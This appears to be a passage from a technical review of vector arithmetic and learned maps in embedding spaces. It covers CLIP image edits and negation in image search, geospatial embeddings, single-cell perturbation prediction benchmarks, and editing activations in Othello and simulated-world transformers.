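Accurate arithmetic on captions didn't guarantee accurate arithmetic on images. With a text encoder built from word vectors, embedding differences changed captions correctly 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for CLIP's text encoder. On images, the success rates were 47.5 percent with the word-vector encoder and 48.2 percent with CLIP's.

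SIMAT only partly tests whether an edit changes things it shouldn't. The stated aim was to replace the cat with a dog and keep everything else as similar as possible, but OSCAR checks only whether the retrieved image matches the target caption, such as "A dog sitting on the grass". An image with a different lawn, different weather and an extra person can still pass. Even so, many edits failed because they brought in the right object but lost the original relation.

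### From a caption to an image embedding

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 is a historical example of a learned map between text and image embeddings. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a "prior" that predicts a CLIP image embedding from a caption and a decoder that turns that embedding into a picture. CLIP already gives the caption an embedding in the same space, so one could skip the prior and feed the text embedding directly to the decoder.

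They compared these options using small versions of the models. The measure was FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better results:

| What the decoder receives | Decoder's training data | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | Image embeddings | 16.55 |
| Text embedding | Text embeddings | 9.16 |
| Image embedding predicted by the prior | Image embeddings | 7.99 |

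Giving the decoder the text embedding without further training produced an FID about twice as high as using the prior. Training the decoder on text embeddings removed 86 percent of that difference, so most of it came from giving text embeddings to a decoder that had been trained on image embeddings. Human judges preferred images made with the prior to images from the decoder trained on text embeddings 57.0 percent of the time for realism and 53.1 percent for fit to the caption. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so the second result is close to a tie.

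The prior is far more flexible than an affine map. Many pictures fit a caption, and a map fitted by squared error would return the average of their embeddings. The better of the two priors Ramesh and colleagues tried is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It can therefore return a different plausible embedding each time. It also receives the words of the caption, which may contain information the text embedding has lost. The comparison didn't include a fitted affine map or a constant shift across the gap, so it doesn't show that such a complex model is necessary.

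Training the generator on a text encoder's output from the start also avoids the gap. Google's Imagen, which *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes as simpler than DALL-E 2, used T5, a very large language model, as its text encoder.

Ramesh and colleagues also tried the same kind of edit as in SIMAT. They took the embedding of a caption for the desired picture, subtracted the embedding of a caption for the current one, scaled the difference to length 1, and rotated the image embedding up to a quarter or half of the way toward it. Their examples include an adult lion becoming a cub and a winter landscape becoming an autumn one. If the two vectors start at right angles, the most strongly edited embedding contains between 0.4 and 1 times as much of the text difference as of the original image, which is a large change, like SIMAT's λ of 3. The examples look convincing, but there is no success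 rate to compare with SIMAT's 15.9 or 35.4 percent.

### Searching for what is absent

Image searches handle queries such as "no dog" badly. In tests on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of labeled images, *Similarity Is Not Logic* found that CLIP ranked images in almost the same order for "no X" as for "a X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X", CLIP ranked an image without X above an image with X in only 11.2 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Five versions of CLIP fine-tuned to improve their handling of negation or word order scored between 9.3 and 19.0 percent.

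The text embeddings contain information about the negation. Subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" leaves a vector of length about 0.31. Ranking images by this difference alone puts the image without X first in 70 percent of comparisons. In the full query, however, the positive score for X outweighs the contribution from this difference. Amplifying the part of the query perpendicular to the embedding of "X" raised the success rate from 12 to about 66 percent.

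Because these differences point in similar directions for different concepts, it is tempting to average them into one offset for "not". This cannot work in general. If t is the embedding of "dog", r the offset and v an image, the score is

(t + r) · v = t · v + r · v

The last term doesn't depend on the concept in the query, so r gives each image a fixed bonus or penalty. It may raise the scores of pictures that look empty, but it can't exclude dogs in one search and cats in another. A control experiment in the study supports this. When the researchers used one concept's perpendicular part to judge another concept, success fell from 65 to 51 percent, which is about chance.

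The study's remedy is to score each image for "dog", convert the score into a number p between 0 and 1, and rank the images by 1 − p. This succeeded in 88.7 percent of comparisons. This method reverses the ranking for "dog", so searching with −t would produce the same order. Flipping the sign is therefore a good way to find images without a dog, even though it is poor at predicting the embedding of a negated sentence.

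This also weakens the study's main conclusion that the failure comes from how the score combines evidence and not from what the encoder represents. For a single concept, the usual dot product works well with the right query vector, but the text encoder doesn't produce that vector for "no dog".

The conclusion is more convincing for queries that combine concepts. CLIP's score for such a query is close to the average of its scores for the separate concepts, whichever logical words connect them. For "neither A nor B", images with neither concept didn't have the highest average score for any pair of concepts. Amplifying the perpendicular part didn't help, because it favored images that contained the concepts.

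The proposed solution uses a language model to split the query into concepts. It then scores each concept separately, replaces the score p with 1 − p for excluded concepts, and combines the scores by a rule suited to "and" or "or". It uses the result to correct CLIP's ordinary score. On a benchmark built for the study, this raised accuracy from 58.3 to 85.5 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for the best fine-tuned model. It helped less on an existing benchmark when the search captions contained negation, placing the right image among the top five for 50.8 percent of queries, up from 48.0 percent. One fine-tuned model reached 67.1 percent, but it was also about 14 points better than CLIP on ordinary captions, so much of its lead may have nothing to do with negation.

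Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, offer an alternative based on fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. For "A but not B", they compare an image's score for A with its score for a text that names both concepts. The basic formula is

S_A − (S_AB − S_A) = 2S_A − S_AB

The formula subtracts the expression in parentheses, which is how much mentioning B raises the score. This is equivalent to searching with the vector 2t_A − t_AB, which applies an offset computed separately for each pair of concepts. The full method also weights the subtraction by how strongly the image matches B. No single query vector can reproduce that weighting, because it multiplies two scores that both depend on the image.

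On COCO with the encoder BLIP-Large, the method raised mean average precision for "A but not B" queries from 0.32 to 0.51. This measure is higher when correct images rank near the top. Averaged over six kinds of query, the ordinary search scored 0.328 and the full method scored 0.438. A much simpler baseline, which removed the direction of an excluded concept and added the vectors of required ones, scored 0.418, achieving about four fifths of the full method's improvement.

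Scoring each concept separately can work worse than searching with the whole query. On a text search benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, Vexler and colleagues found that, with one encoder, standard fuzzy logic scored 0.056, ordinary search 0.065, and their own method 0.079. Methods that score concepts separately also depend on how well the encoder recognizes each concept. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, accuracy after the correction was 90.4 percent when CLIP recognized every concept in the query well, but 76.0 percent when it recognized at least one poorly.

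### When adding a vector edits images well

The strongest evidence in favor of simple arithmetic comes from Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*. They edit the text embeddings that an image generator reads, in order to make a person smile more or a photograph look more like a cartoon:

1. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person".
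2. The method averages the embeddings of the words that express the attribute on each side, then subtracts one average from the other.
3. A language model chooses which words of the user's prompt to edit, and the method adds a multiple of the difference to their embeddings.
4. A search tries different multiples, compares the generated images, and keeps the range in which the picture changes smoothly without drifting too far from the original.

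A separate vision model scored how much more clearly the edited image showed the attribute. With the generator FLUX.dev, the offset scored 0.38, compared with 0.36 and 0.18 for two methods that require training. With a stronger generator, Qwen-Image-Edit, the offset scored 0.63. Two trained methods scored 0.75 and 0.48 with another generator, so the differences between their scores and the offset's may partly reflect the generators.

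The result depends heavily on which tokens are edited. Editing only the first token scored 0.15. Editing all tokens scored 0.44, slightly more than editing the selected ones, but it caused much more collateral change, as the perceptual distance to the original image rose from 0.20 to 0.34.

Several differences help explain why adding a vector works here and often fails in SIMAT. Ekin and Gandelsman add a text difference to text embeddings, and their generator was trained on embeddings from the same encoder. SIMAT adds a text difference to image embeddings. The generator can also draw a new picture for the edited embedding, whereas a search must choose from a fixed collection, where many wrong pictures may be closer to that embedding than the right one. SIMAT uses one λ for all requests, while the generator's edits get their own range of strengths, and finding that range takes about 14 trial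 images per prompt on average.

The requested changes differ too. Smiling, aging and snow are matters of degree, so adding more of the same vector can strengthen the attribute. "No dog" requires the search to reverse its response to whatever the query names, which a fixed offset cannot do. Even for gradual changes, a direction that works in one part of the space may not work in another. *PolyGandr* (Li, Li et al., 2026) therefore treats vector addition in its image-editing interface as a fast approximation that users should inspect and adjust.

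### What decoded images can and cannot show

Ramesh and colleagues decoded the same CLIP embedding several times with different random noise to see what it contained. The embedding probably contains the features that appear in every resulting picture, such as a clock in a painting, and lacks those that vary.

They also decoded the embedding of a photo of an apple with a label reading "iPod". CLIP gave the description "Granny Smith" a probability of 0.02 percent and "iPod" 99.98 percent, but the decoder usually drew apples and never drew iPods. The embedding still contained information about the apple, even though comparing it with text embeddings suggested otherwise.

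Errors in decoded images are harder to interpret. When Ramesh and colleagues decoded scenes with several colored objects, the colors often ended up on the wrong objects. They suspect that CLIP's embedding doesn't record which color belongs to which object, but the decoder could also have caused some of the errors. Ekin and Gandelsman could not edit an image to give a hand six fingers, but their generator produced five even when the prompt asked for six, so the failed edit is weak evidence about the direction they added.

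A good picture can also mislead, because the decoder learned to produce realistic images and fills in whatever the embedding leaves out. In the edits that turned a lion into a cub, the decoder also started from noise recovered from the original photograph, which contains the details that CLIP's embedding lacks. An unchanged background therefore doesn't prove that the edit preserved the background information in the embedding.

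## Checking edits against measurements of land and cells

Measurements such as the rainfall at a location or the activity of a gene don't depend on a decoder that fills in missing details, so they are a more reliable check on an edit than a generated picture. But true before-and-after pairs are often unavailable. Nobody can increase the rainfall on a mountain and then photograph it again, and measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell.

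### Making a place wetter

Rahman and colleagues used 12.1 million AlphaEarth embeddings of the continental United States, taken at points about 2.75 km apart for each year from 2017 to 2023. For every point they also had 26 environmental variables, including rainfall, temperature, vegetation and elevation. They tried three kinds of arithmetic on the embeddings, found the real embedding nearest to each result, and looked up its variables.

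In the first experiment, the researchers tried to change a single property. At each of 500 starting locations, they took the 100 nearest embeddings and computed the directions in which these varied most, called principal components. They picked the one most correlated with the target property and moved the embedding along it. A direction chosen for the whole country worked barely better than a random one. Local directions worked somewhat better but also changed other properties substantially.

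In the second experiment, Rahman and colleagues tried to give one location the rainfall of another while keeping its own terrain and vegetation. They found the components most correlated with rainfall at the first location and replaced their values with the second location's. In the third experiment, they copied the word analogy test. If A is dry and B is wet but otherwise similar, adding B − A to a third location C should give a wetter C. Neither experiment produced embeddings with the expected properties. The written description leaves some doubt about which analogy they tested, because it also gives the formula as A − B + C, which would make C drier.

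An offset from one location can work at another only if the same direction means the same thing in both places. Rahman and colleagues compared the main local directions at 10,000 locations with those at adjacent ones, and the angle was more than 60 degrees for 84 percent of the locations. Two sets of directions have several angles between them, and they do not say which one they used, so this figure is hard to interpret by itself. But other measurements agree with it. The strongest local direction had an average absolute cosine of only 0.17 with the strongest national one, compared with 0.10 for random directions in 64 dimensions.

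### Why better predictors moved the target less

Because the principal components may have been poor guesses at the right directions, Rahman and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each property from all 64 numbers. The national probes explained 84 percent of the variation in rainfall and 98 percent of the variation in elevation. But moving an embedding one standard deviation along the probes' directions changed the target property by only 0.007 standard deviations, compared with 0.073 for the local principal components.

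Rahman and colleagues blame the curvature of the space, arguing that a direction fitted to 100 neighbors stops working one step outside the neighborhood. This seems incomplete, because a step of one standard deviation normally stays within the neighborhood. Step length is another possible explanation. In the original experiment, they measured the standard deviation along the chosen direction, so steps are long along the leading principal components, where neighbors vary a lot. A probe can rely on directions in which neighbors hardly differ, and a step of one standard deviation there is short. The nearest real embedding may then be the starting location itself, perhaps in another year, much as the word analogy test tends to return one of its input words.

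A direction that predicts a property perfectly can be the wrong direction for editing it. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is rainfall plus elevation and another is elevation. Subtracting the second from the first gives the rainfall exactly, so a linear probe for rainfall has the direction (1, −1). But if a place gets more rain at the same elevation, its embedding moves along (1, 0). A step along (1, −1) would also lower the elevation.

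Searching the unedited embeddings worked much better. The ten nearest neighbors of a location usually had similar environments, most reliably in the Great Plains and least reliably in the Pacific Northwest. When a language model could look up such data, another model rated its answers 3.79 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.03 when it could not. But finding similar places is easier than constructing the embedding of a place that differs in one chosen respect.

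Rahman and colleagues used their probes, which predicted environmental properties, only to obtain directions for addition. They did not fit a map from one embedding to another, so the study is evidence that these offsets fail, but not that a learned map would succeed. To test such a map, the seven years of data could be used to pair the same location in a dry year and a wet year, although other conditions would also differ between the years.

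### From untreated cells to treated ones

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Biologists would like to use such data to predict how cells will respond to a perturbation, such as a drug or a change in one of their genes, before doing the experiment. They can't measure the same cell before and after a perturbation, so they have separate groups of untreated and treated cells, with no pairing between them.

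scGen, which Mohammad Lotfollahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles this with an offset. As *Adaptive resampling for improved machine learning in imbalanced single-cell datasets* describes it, a neural network learns to compress each cell's gene activity into an embedding and to reconstruct the activity from it. The average difference between treated and untreated embeddings is a vector δ. To predict the treated state of a new cell with embedding z, scGen computes z + δ and decodes the result. The decoder is nonlinear, so the same δ can change gene activity differently in different cells.

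Bunne, Stark and colleagues (2023) replaced the offset with a learned map in *Learning single-cell perturbation responses using neural optimal transport*. Their method, CellOT, looks for a function that moves the untreated cells so that, as a group, they match the treated ones. Many functions can do this. If a gene's activity has the same symmetric spread around 0 before treatment and around 1 afterward, both x + 1 and 1 − x give a perfect match, but the second reverses the order of the cells. CellOT chooses the function that moves the cells as little as possible overall. This function is the gradient of a convex function, which a neural network learns. Because 1 − x is not the gradient of a convex function, CellOT could not learn it even if it were correct.

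A map can also capture responses that vary between cells. Suppose a drug raises a gene's activity by 2 in half of the cells and does nothing to the others. Adding 1 to the gene's activity in every cell gives the correct average, but no cell responds that way. Bunne and colleagues found that scGen and a similar method tended to get the average right but miss this kind of variation.

CellOT was tested on two sets of cancer drug data, one with protein measurements from two melanoma cell lines under 34 treatments, and the other with gene activity measurements under 9 treatments. Predictions were scored by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions and is lower for a better match. The older methods often improved little on the identity baseline, which here means returning the untreated cells, while CellOT came close to the score of a second sample of real treated cells.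 Across all treatments, CellOT's MMD was lower than that of the older methods, typically by a factor of about ten. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of measure, since CellOT is trained to match distributions.

### A new patient or a new kind of cell

Bunne and colleagues also used blood cells from eight people with lupus, measured with and without interferon-β, a protein that activates immune defenses. They trained CellOT on seven patients and used it to predict the treated cells of the eighth. CellOT again beat scGen and was nearly as accurate as when its training data included half of the eighth patient's cells. But with brain tumor samples from seven patients, both CellOT and the older methods failed for patients whose responses were unlike those of the others.

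An independent test on the lupus data had the opposite result. In *scArchon*, Radig, Droit and colleagues (2026) compared nine tools and found that CellOT consistently performed worst on these data, while scGen was among the best. They first checked that they could reproduce each tool's published results, so a faulty installation is an unlikely explanation. The results may differ because the tests held out different data. Bunne and colleagues left out a patient, whose cell types also occurred in the other patients. Radig and colleagues left out one of seven types of immune cell, so CellOT had to make predictions in a region where it had no training data. An offset can still work there, since different immune cells respond to interferon in broadly similar ways.

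The choice of species may explain another disagreement. Bunne and colleagues reported accurate predictions of immune responses in species left out of CellOT's training data, but they held out only rats or mice, so that data always included another rodent. Radig and colleagues held out each of four species in turn, including pigs and rabbits. None of the nine tools' predictions overlapped well with the real treated cells, and adding the average change in gene activity was among the best methods by squared error.

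scGen can also cause a great deal of collateral change. For one type of immune cell, Radig and colleagues looked for biological processes whose genes were overrepresented among those that changed most. They found 72 such processes in the real treated cells and 252 in scGen's predictions, with 41 in common. Many of these processes share genes, so the counts exaggerate the number of separate errors. But for four of the extra processes that they examined, the genes were significantly more active in the predicted cells than in the real ones.

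### Matching scGen without a neural network

In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked what scGen adds to a plain offset in gene activity. Using the lupus data with one cell type held out, they found that most of the difference between the two methods came from the offset's length. Monocytes, for example, respond to interferon more strongly than average, so the average offset is too short for them. They could predict the right length using only the untreated activity of genes that interferon affects in other cell types.

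Their full method also gives more weight to the responses of cell types that look similar before treatment. It then transforms each gene's activity x as follows:

x′ = m + (x − c)√(v/u)

Here c and u are the gene's mean and variance in the untreated cells, and m and v are the predicted mean and variance after treatment. This affine map is applied to each gene separately, with m and v estimated from other cell types. The table gives the R² for the 100 genes that responded most, where 1 would mean a perfect prediction of their average activity.

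| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Average offset in gene activity | 0.810 |
| Same offset with a predicted length | 0.872 |
| scGen | 0.868 |
| Full affine method | 0.924 |

The affine method also had an MMD of 0.027, compared with 0.230 for scGen. It beat scGen on the 100 most affected genes in three other datasets, two on gut infections and one on immune responses in different species. Sun and colleagues did not test CellOT. They warn that their method would probably fail if a treatment turned cells into a different type instead of strengthening or weakening an existing response.

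A classifier could tell the predicted cells from real ones almost perfectly, whichever method produced them. Even cells drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the correct means and covariances were easy to recognize, because about 95 percent of the real measurements are exactly zero. A low MMD therefore doesn't mean that an edited cell is indistinguishable from a real one.

### Adding the effects of two genes

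Predicting the effects of gene edits is a different problem, because the model must handle new edits instead of new cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models on this task in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models, which had first learned from measurements of many cells without being trained for this task.

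They began with an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. For genes A and B, the main baseline was

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

where y_A and y_B are the average measurements after changing each gene alone and y₀ is the average without any change. This is the same arithmetic as "king" − "man" + "woman", applied to measurements instead of embeddings. The measurements are logarithms, so if one edit doubles a gene's activity and the other triples it, the formula predicts a sixfold increase.

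All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum, which used no data on pairs. The sum does well because most effects add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined 1,000 genes in each of the 124 pairs and found a clear departure from the sum in only 5,035 cases, or 4 percent. Biologists are often most interested in these exceptions, which the sum cannot predict. But the deep models were no better at finding them than a baseline that predicted no change from untreated cells.

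Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. They also found that additive and linear baselines often beat more complex models on pairs of edits when the training data included one or both of the single edits. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) argues for a deep model on the grounds that it also preserves variation between individual cells. The sum predicts only an average, so this could be an advantage even where the sum predicts the average better.

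### Genes that nobody has changed before

When the edited gene is missing from the training data, there is no measured effect to add. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two baselines here. One ignored which gene the experiment had changed and always predicted the average result of all the edits in the training data. The other was a learned linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Each row of G describes a gene whose activity the researchers measured, each row of P describes an edit, and b is the average from the first baseline. Each row of G and P has ten numbers, so the fitted matrix W has only 100 entries. On three datasets, none of the deep models consistently beat either baseline. Several of the deep models predicted nearly the same activity for most genes, regardless of which gene was edited.

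Earlier claims of success relied on weaker comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS, a deep model, with a prediction of no change, another deep model and a model based on a network of gene interactions. It did not compare GEARS with the average of other edits, which is much harder to beat.

That average is a strong baseline because different edits often have similar effects. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) measures this similarity by taking the cosine between each edit's effect and the average effect, then averaging the cosines. If the result is close to 1, a single offset points in roughly the right direction for every edit, and a model can score well without distinguishing between genes. *Systema* (2025) found that baselines built from such averages performed about as well as three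 established models on ten datasets.

Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found that some learned models do better than the average. They compared methods on six datasets, scoring up to 200 of the genes that changed most after each edit:

| Method | Correlation with the measured change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training edits | 0.489 | 0.124 |
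| Linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 0.477 | 0.143 |
| GEARS | 0.452 | 0.165 |
| Linear regression on scFoundation embeddings | 0.460 | 0.123 |
| Random forest on scFoundation embeddings | 0.519 | 0.118 |
| Random forest on known gene functions | 0.548 | 0.127 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, so it is nonlinear but much simpler than a deep network. scFoundation had failed to beat the simple baselines, as had other foundation models, but its embeddings were still useful, and a random forest used them better than linear regression did. A single score can mislead, since the method with the highest correlation in the table had a slightly larger squared error than the plain average.

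Panagopoulos and colleagues say their results disagree with the earlier finding that simple linear models are highly competitive. They suspect this is because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly scored models on the 1,000 most active genes, many of which an edit may hardly affect. But the two studies agree on the main point, because GEARS does not beat the average in either. The newer result shows that nonlinear models can help, but it does not show that deep models do.

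Other researchers report success with deep models. Zhu and Jerby (2025), in *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects*, found that their model consistently beat GEARS, the foundation model scGPT and a regression method called GenePert. They also found that common measures make trivial models look predictive. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) describes the question as unsettled.

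### Known edits in a new cell line

Linear maps have done especially well when the edit is familiar but the cells are new. In the single-gene tests of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, their linear model with descriptions of the edits learned from a different cell line consistently beat every other method, including the same model with descriptions taken from foundation models. Data from actual edits were therefore more useful than much more data from undisturbed cells.

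Newer comparisons also favor linear models. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) presents a deep model, but a linear model did better when both were trained on three cell lines and tested on a fourth. The linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the measured changes, compared with 0.460 for the paper's deep model. No other deep model in the comparison did better. In *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), the linear model BiPert averaged 0.47 across four held-out cell lines, compared with 0.39 for GenePert. BiPert also beat several deep models, including the recent model State.

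### How the score changes the winner

The choice of measure can hide most of these differences. For edits to new genes, Li and colleagues found a correlation above 0.95 between predicted and measured gene activity in most of their datasets, with little difference between methods. Most genes barely respond to an edit, so even a prediction of no change gets a high score. The weakest edits received the best scores for the same reason. When Li and colleagues instead compared predicted and measured changes relative to untreated cells, predictions were more accurate for the stronger edits.

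They also checked whether each method identified the genes that changed most. PerturbNet, a deep generative model, was clearly the best, with an average overlap of 0.56, while most other methods failed to identify these genes reliably in several datasets. PerturbNet predicts a whole population of cells instead of one average cell, and the statistical tests for changed genes depend on variation among cells. Its lead may therefore come partly from more realistic variation, and not only from better predictions of the average change.

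Those tests can badly mislead when a method predicts only an average. Researchers often copy such a prediction until there are as many predicted cells as real ones. Panagopoulos and colleagues showed that the test treats these copies as independent evidence. With 100 untreated cells, using 100 copies instead of one makes the test statistic 7.6 times as large. Even the baseline that returned the average untreated cell appeared to change gene activity significantly in 69 percent of the tests. This can happen because many genes are inactive in most cells, so the average lies above the typical value, and copying it makes this difference look like an effect.

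## Editing the state of models trained on simulated worlds

A simulator stores the state of its world explicitly, so a researcher can change that state, run the simulator for one step and see what should happen next. This allows an unusually exact test of edits to activations, in which the researcher trains a network on the simulator's output, edits an activation to match an altered world, and compares the network's next prediction with the simulator's. Edits to sentences can't be tested as exactly, because a headline can have several reasonable negations.

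The success of an edit is easy to overstate when there is no known correct result to compare it with. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted linear probes to networks that predict the Atari games Breakout and Pong, then pushed activations in one of the Breakout networks along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, but larger pushes in a random direction would probably do the same. Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball or paddle ended up where it should have.

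### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no board and no rules, yet its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time.

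A nonlinear probe could read the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe read a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so memorized games can't explain the result.

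Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this to labelling the discs as black or white. The activations distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent. Let m be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if mp = 1, and a linear probe cannot compute this product from separate directions for m and p. Linear probes that labelled the discs "mine" or "yours" were up to 99.6 percent accurate. Adding the probe's direction for the desired owner at every layer then worked as well as gradient descent, leaving 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without an edit.

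Simple addition can therefore edit a network's state. But changing a disc's color requires choosing the "mine" or the "yours" direction according to the disc's current owner, so no single offset works for every disc. Using a gender offset similarly requires knowing whether a word is male or female.

Other researchers have extended the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found the board layout in all of them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two versions of the game. They could edit a network's representation of the board in one version nearly as well with probes fitted to the other version as with probes fitted to the same one. In one pair, the versions had the same rules but different tokens for the squares. The researchers fitted one rotation from the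 activations for the first version to those for the second. When they applied it to the activations for a game in the first version, at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the second almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions were much worse than random guessing.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) reported an early sign that accurate probes don't guarantee successful edits. They changed the board that a probe read and converted it back into an activation with a fitted inverse of the probe. The edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probe was 99.5 percent accurate. The edits also failed in a one-layer network, although a probe could read its board too.

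### Two worlds and three editors

Brodjian and colleagues asked which features of a world make its state editable. They trained a separate transformer of the same design on each world, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Every network closed at least 99 percent of the gap between a trivial guess and the best possible prediction, so weak prediction can't explain the failed edits.

One world was Othello, in its standard form and three simplified ones:

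- With adjacent placement, players may place a disc next to any of their own, and trapped discs still change color.
- With adjacent placement and no flipping, discs keep their color forever.
- With standard placement and no flipping, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its color.

Each edit changed the color of one disc after 20 moves.

The other world, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move in straight lines at constant speed, and an observer looks at them along 128 rays. Each ray records the brightness of the first disc it hits, or 0 if it hits nothing, so a frame is a row of 128 numbers. A frame doesn't show distance directly, but a nearer disc covers more rays. The world's state is eight numbers, the position and velocity of each disc in two dimensions. An edit moves one disc to a random place and leaves both velocities unchanged. In other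 versions, the observer has as few as five rays, or discs vanish for up to 12 frames at a time.

Brodjian and colleagues compared three ways of changing the activation z at the latest step so that it would match an edited state s*.

**Probe injection** uses a linear probe, which reads the state as Wz + b:

z* = z + αW⁺(s* − Wz − b)

Here W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, this is the smallest change that makes the probe output s* exactly. If the probe was accurate before the edit, the same change of state always adds nearly the same vector, so this editor nearly amounts to adding an offset in a fitted direction.

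**Gradient steering** uses a nonlinear probe f and repeats a small step 100 times:

z ← z − η∇L(f(z), s*)

L measures how far the probe's reading is from s*, and η is the step size. The editor takes this step at a chosen layer and again at later layers.

**The inverse map** runs in the opposite direction to a probe:

z* = g(s*)

A small neural network g predicts the activation from the state, and its output replaces the old activation at one layer. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) also fitted maps from known features to activations, for text and speech models, but did not use them for editing.

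Brodjian and colleagues fitted the probes and the inverse map to ordinary pairs of states and activations, about 1.2 million for most tests. They used no edited states paired with their correct outcomes. The inverse map only has to learn which activations usually go with which states, whereas the learned maps for negation or word relations needed before-and-after pairs.

### Edit Index and Edit Fidelity

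An edit can move a disc to the right place and ruin the rest of the frame, so Brodjian and colleagues used two scores. The Edit Index covers only the rays or squares that the edit should change:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_old is the distance from the edited prediction to the correct output for the original world, and d_new is its distance to the correct output for the edited world. The index is −1 if the prediction matches the original world and 1 if it matches the edited one. Unedited predictions scored between −0.98 and −0.89.

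Edit Fidelity covers the whole output:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit) / (error with no edit)

Both errors are measured against the correct output for the edited world. A score of 0 matches the identity baseline, and a score of 1 is perfect.

Both scores are necessary because an index of 0 is ambiguous. If a ray should change from 0.8 to 0, a prediction of 0.4 is equally far from both, and so is a badly damaged frame that resembles neither. Brodjian and colleagues counted an editor as successful if its index was at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25. An index of 0.4 means the prediction is 2.3 times as close to the edited world as to the original.

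The table gives the Edit Index, with Edit Fidelity in parentheses, for each editor at its best layer and strength.

| World | Probe injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.82 (0.70) | 0.83 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.62) |
| Adjacent placement | 0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | 0.66 (0.49) |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
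| Standard placement, no flipping | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | −0.10 (0.04) | −0.16 (0.04) | 0.59 (0.66) |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.14 (0.15) | −0.10 (0.14) | 0.81 (0.77) |

All three editors work in standard Othello, but only the inverse map works in Rayworld. The probe editors fail there even though a linear probe explains 87 percent of the variation in the state and a nonlinear probe explains 97 percent. With α = 1, the linear probe reads the disc's new position exactly, but the disc in the predicted frame stays where it was. The settings that produced the −0.10 in the table seem mostly to damage the old frame. Other settings gave better fidelity (0.13) but an index of only −0.45.

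The probe's direction may have been the wrong one for editing, as with the probes for rainfall, so Brodjian and colleagues also tried a more direct offset. They measured how much the average activation shifts when each number in the state increases, and moved the activation by that amount. The best result in standard Rayworld was an index of −0.02 with a fidelity of 0.02.

### Why simpler rules made Othello harder to edit

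Each simplification of the game made the network harder to edit, although one might expect the opposite. Brodjian and colleagues explain this by where and why the standard network builds its representation of the board.

In standard Othello, the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth layers. After the sixth, its index fell from 0.81 to 0.39 and its fidelity became negative, although the probes' accuracy kept rising to the last layer. The team then prevented some layers from reading earlier moves. Blocking the last two layers barely affected the network's predictions, but blocking every layer from the fifth onward clearly harmed them. The first five layers thus seem to compute the board from the moves, and the rest use it to compute the legal moves. An edit made too early is followed by layers that are still collecting information from the real game, while one made too late lacks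 the details about legal moves that the network has already computed. This would also explain why the edits by Hazineh and colleagues failed in the last two layers.

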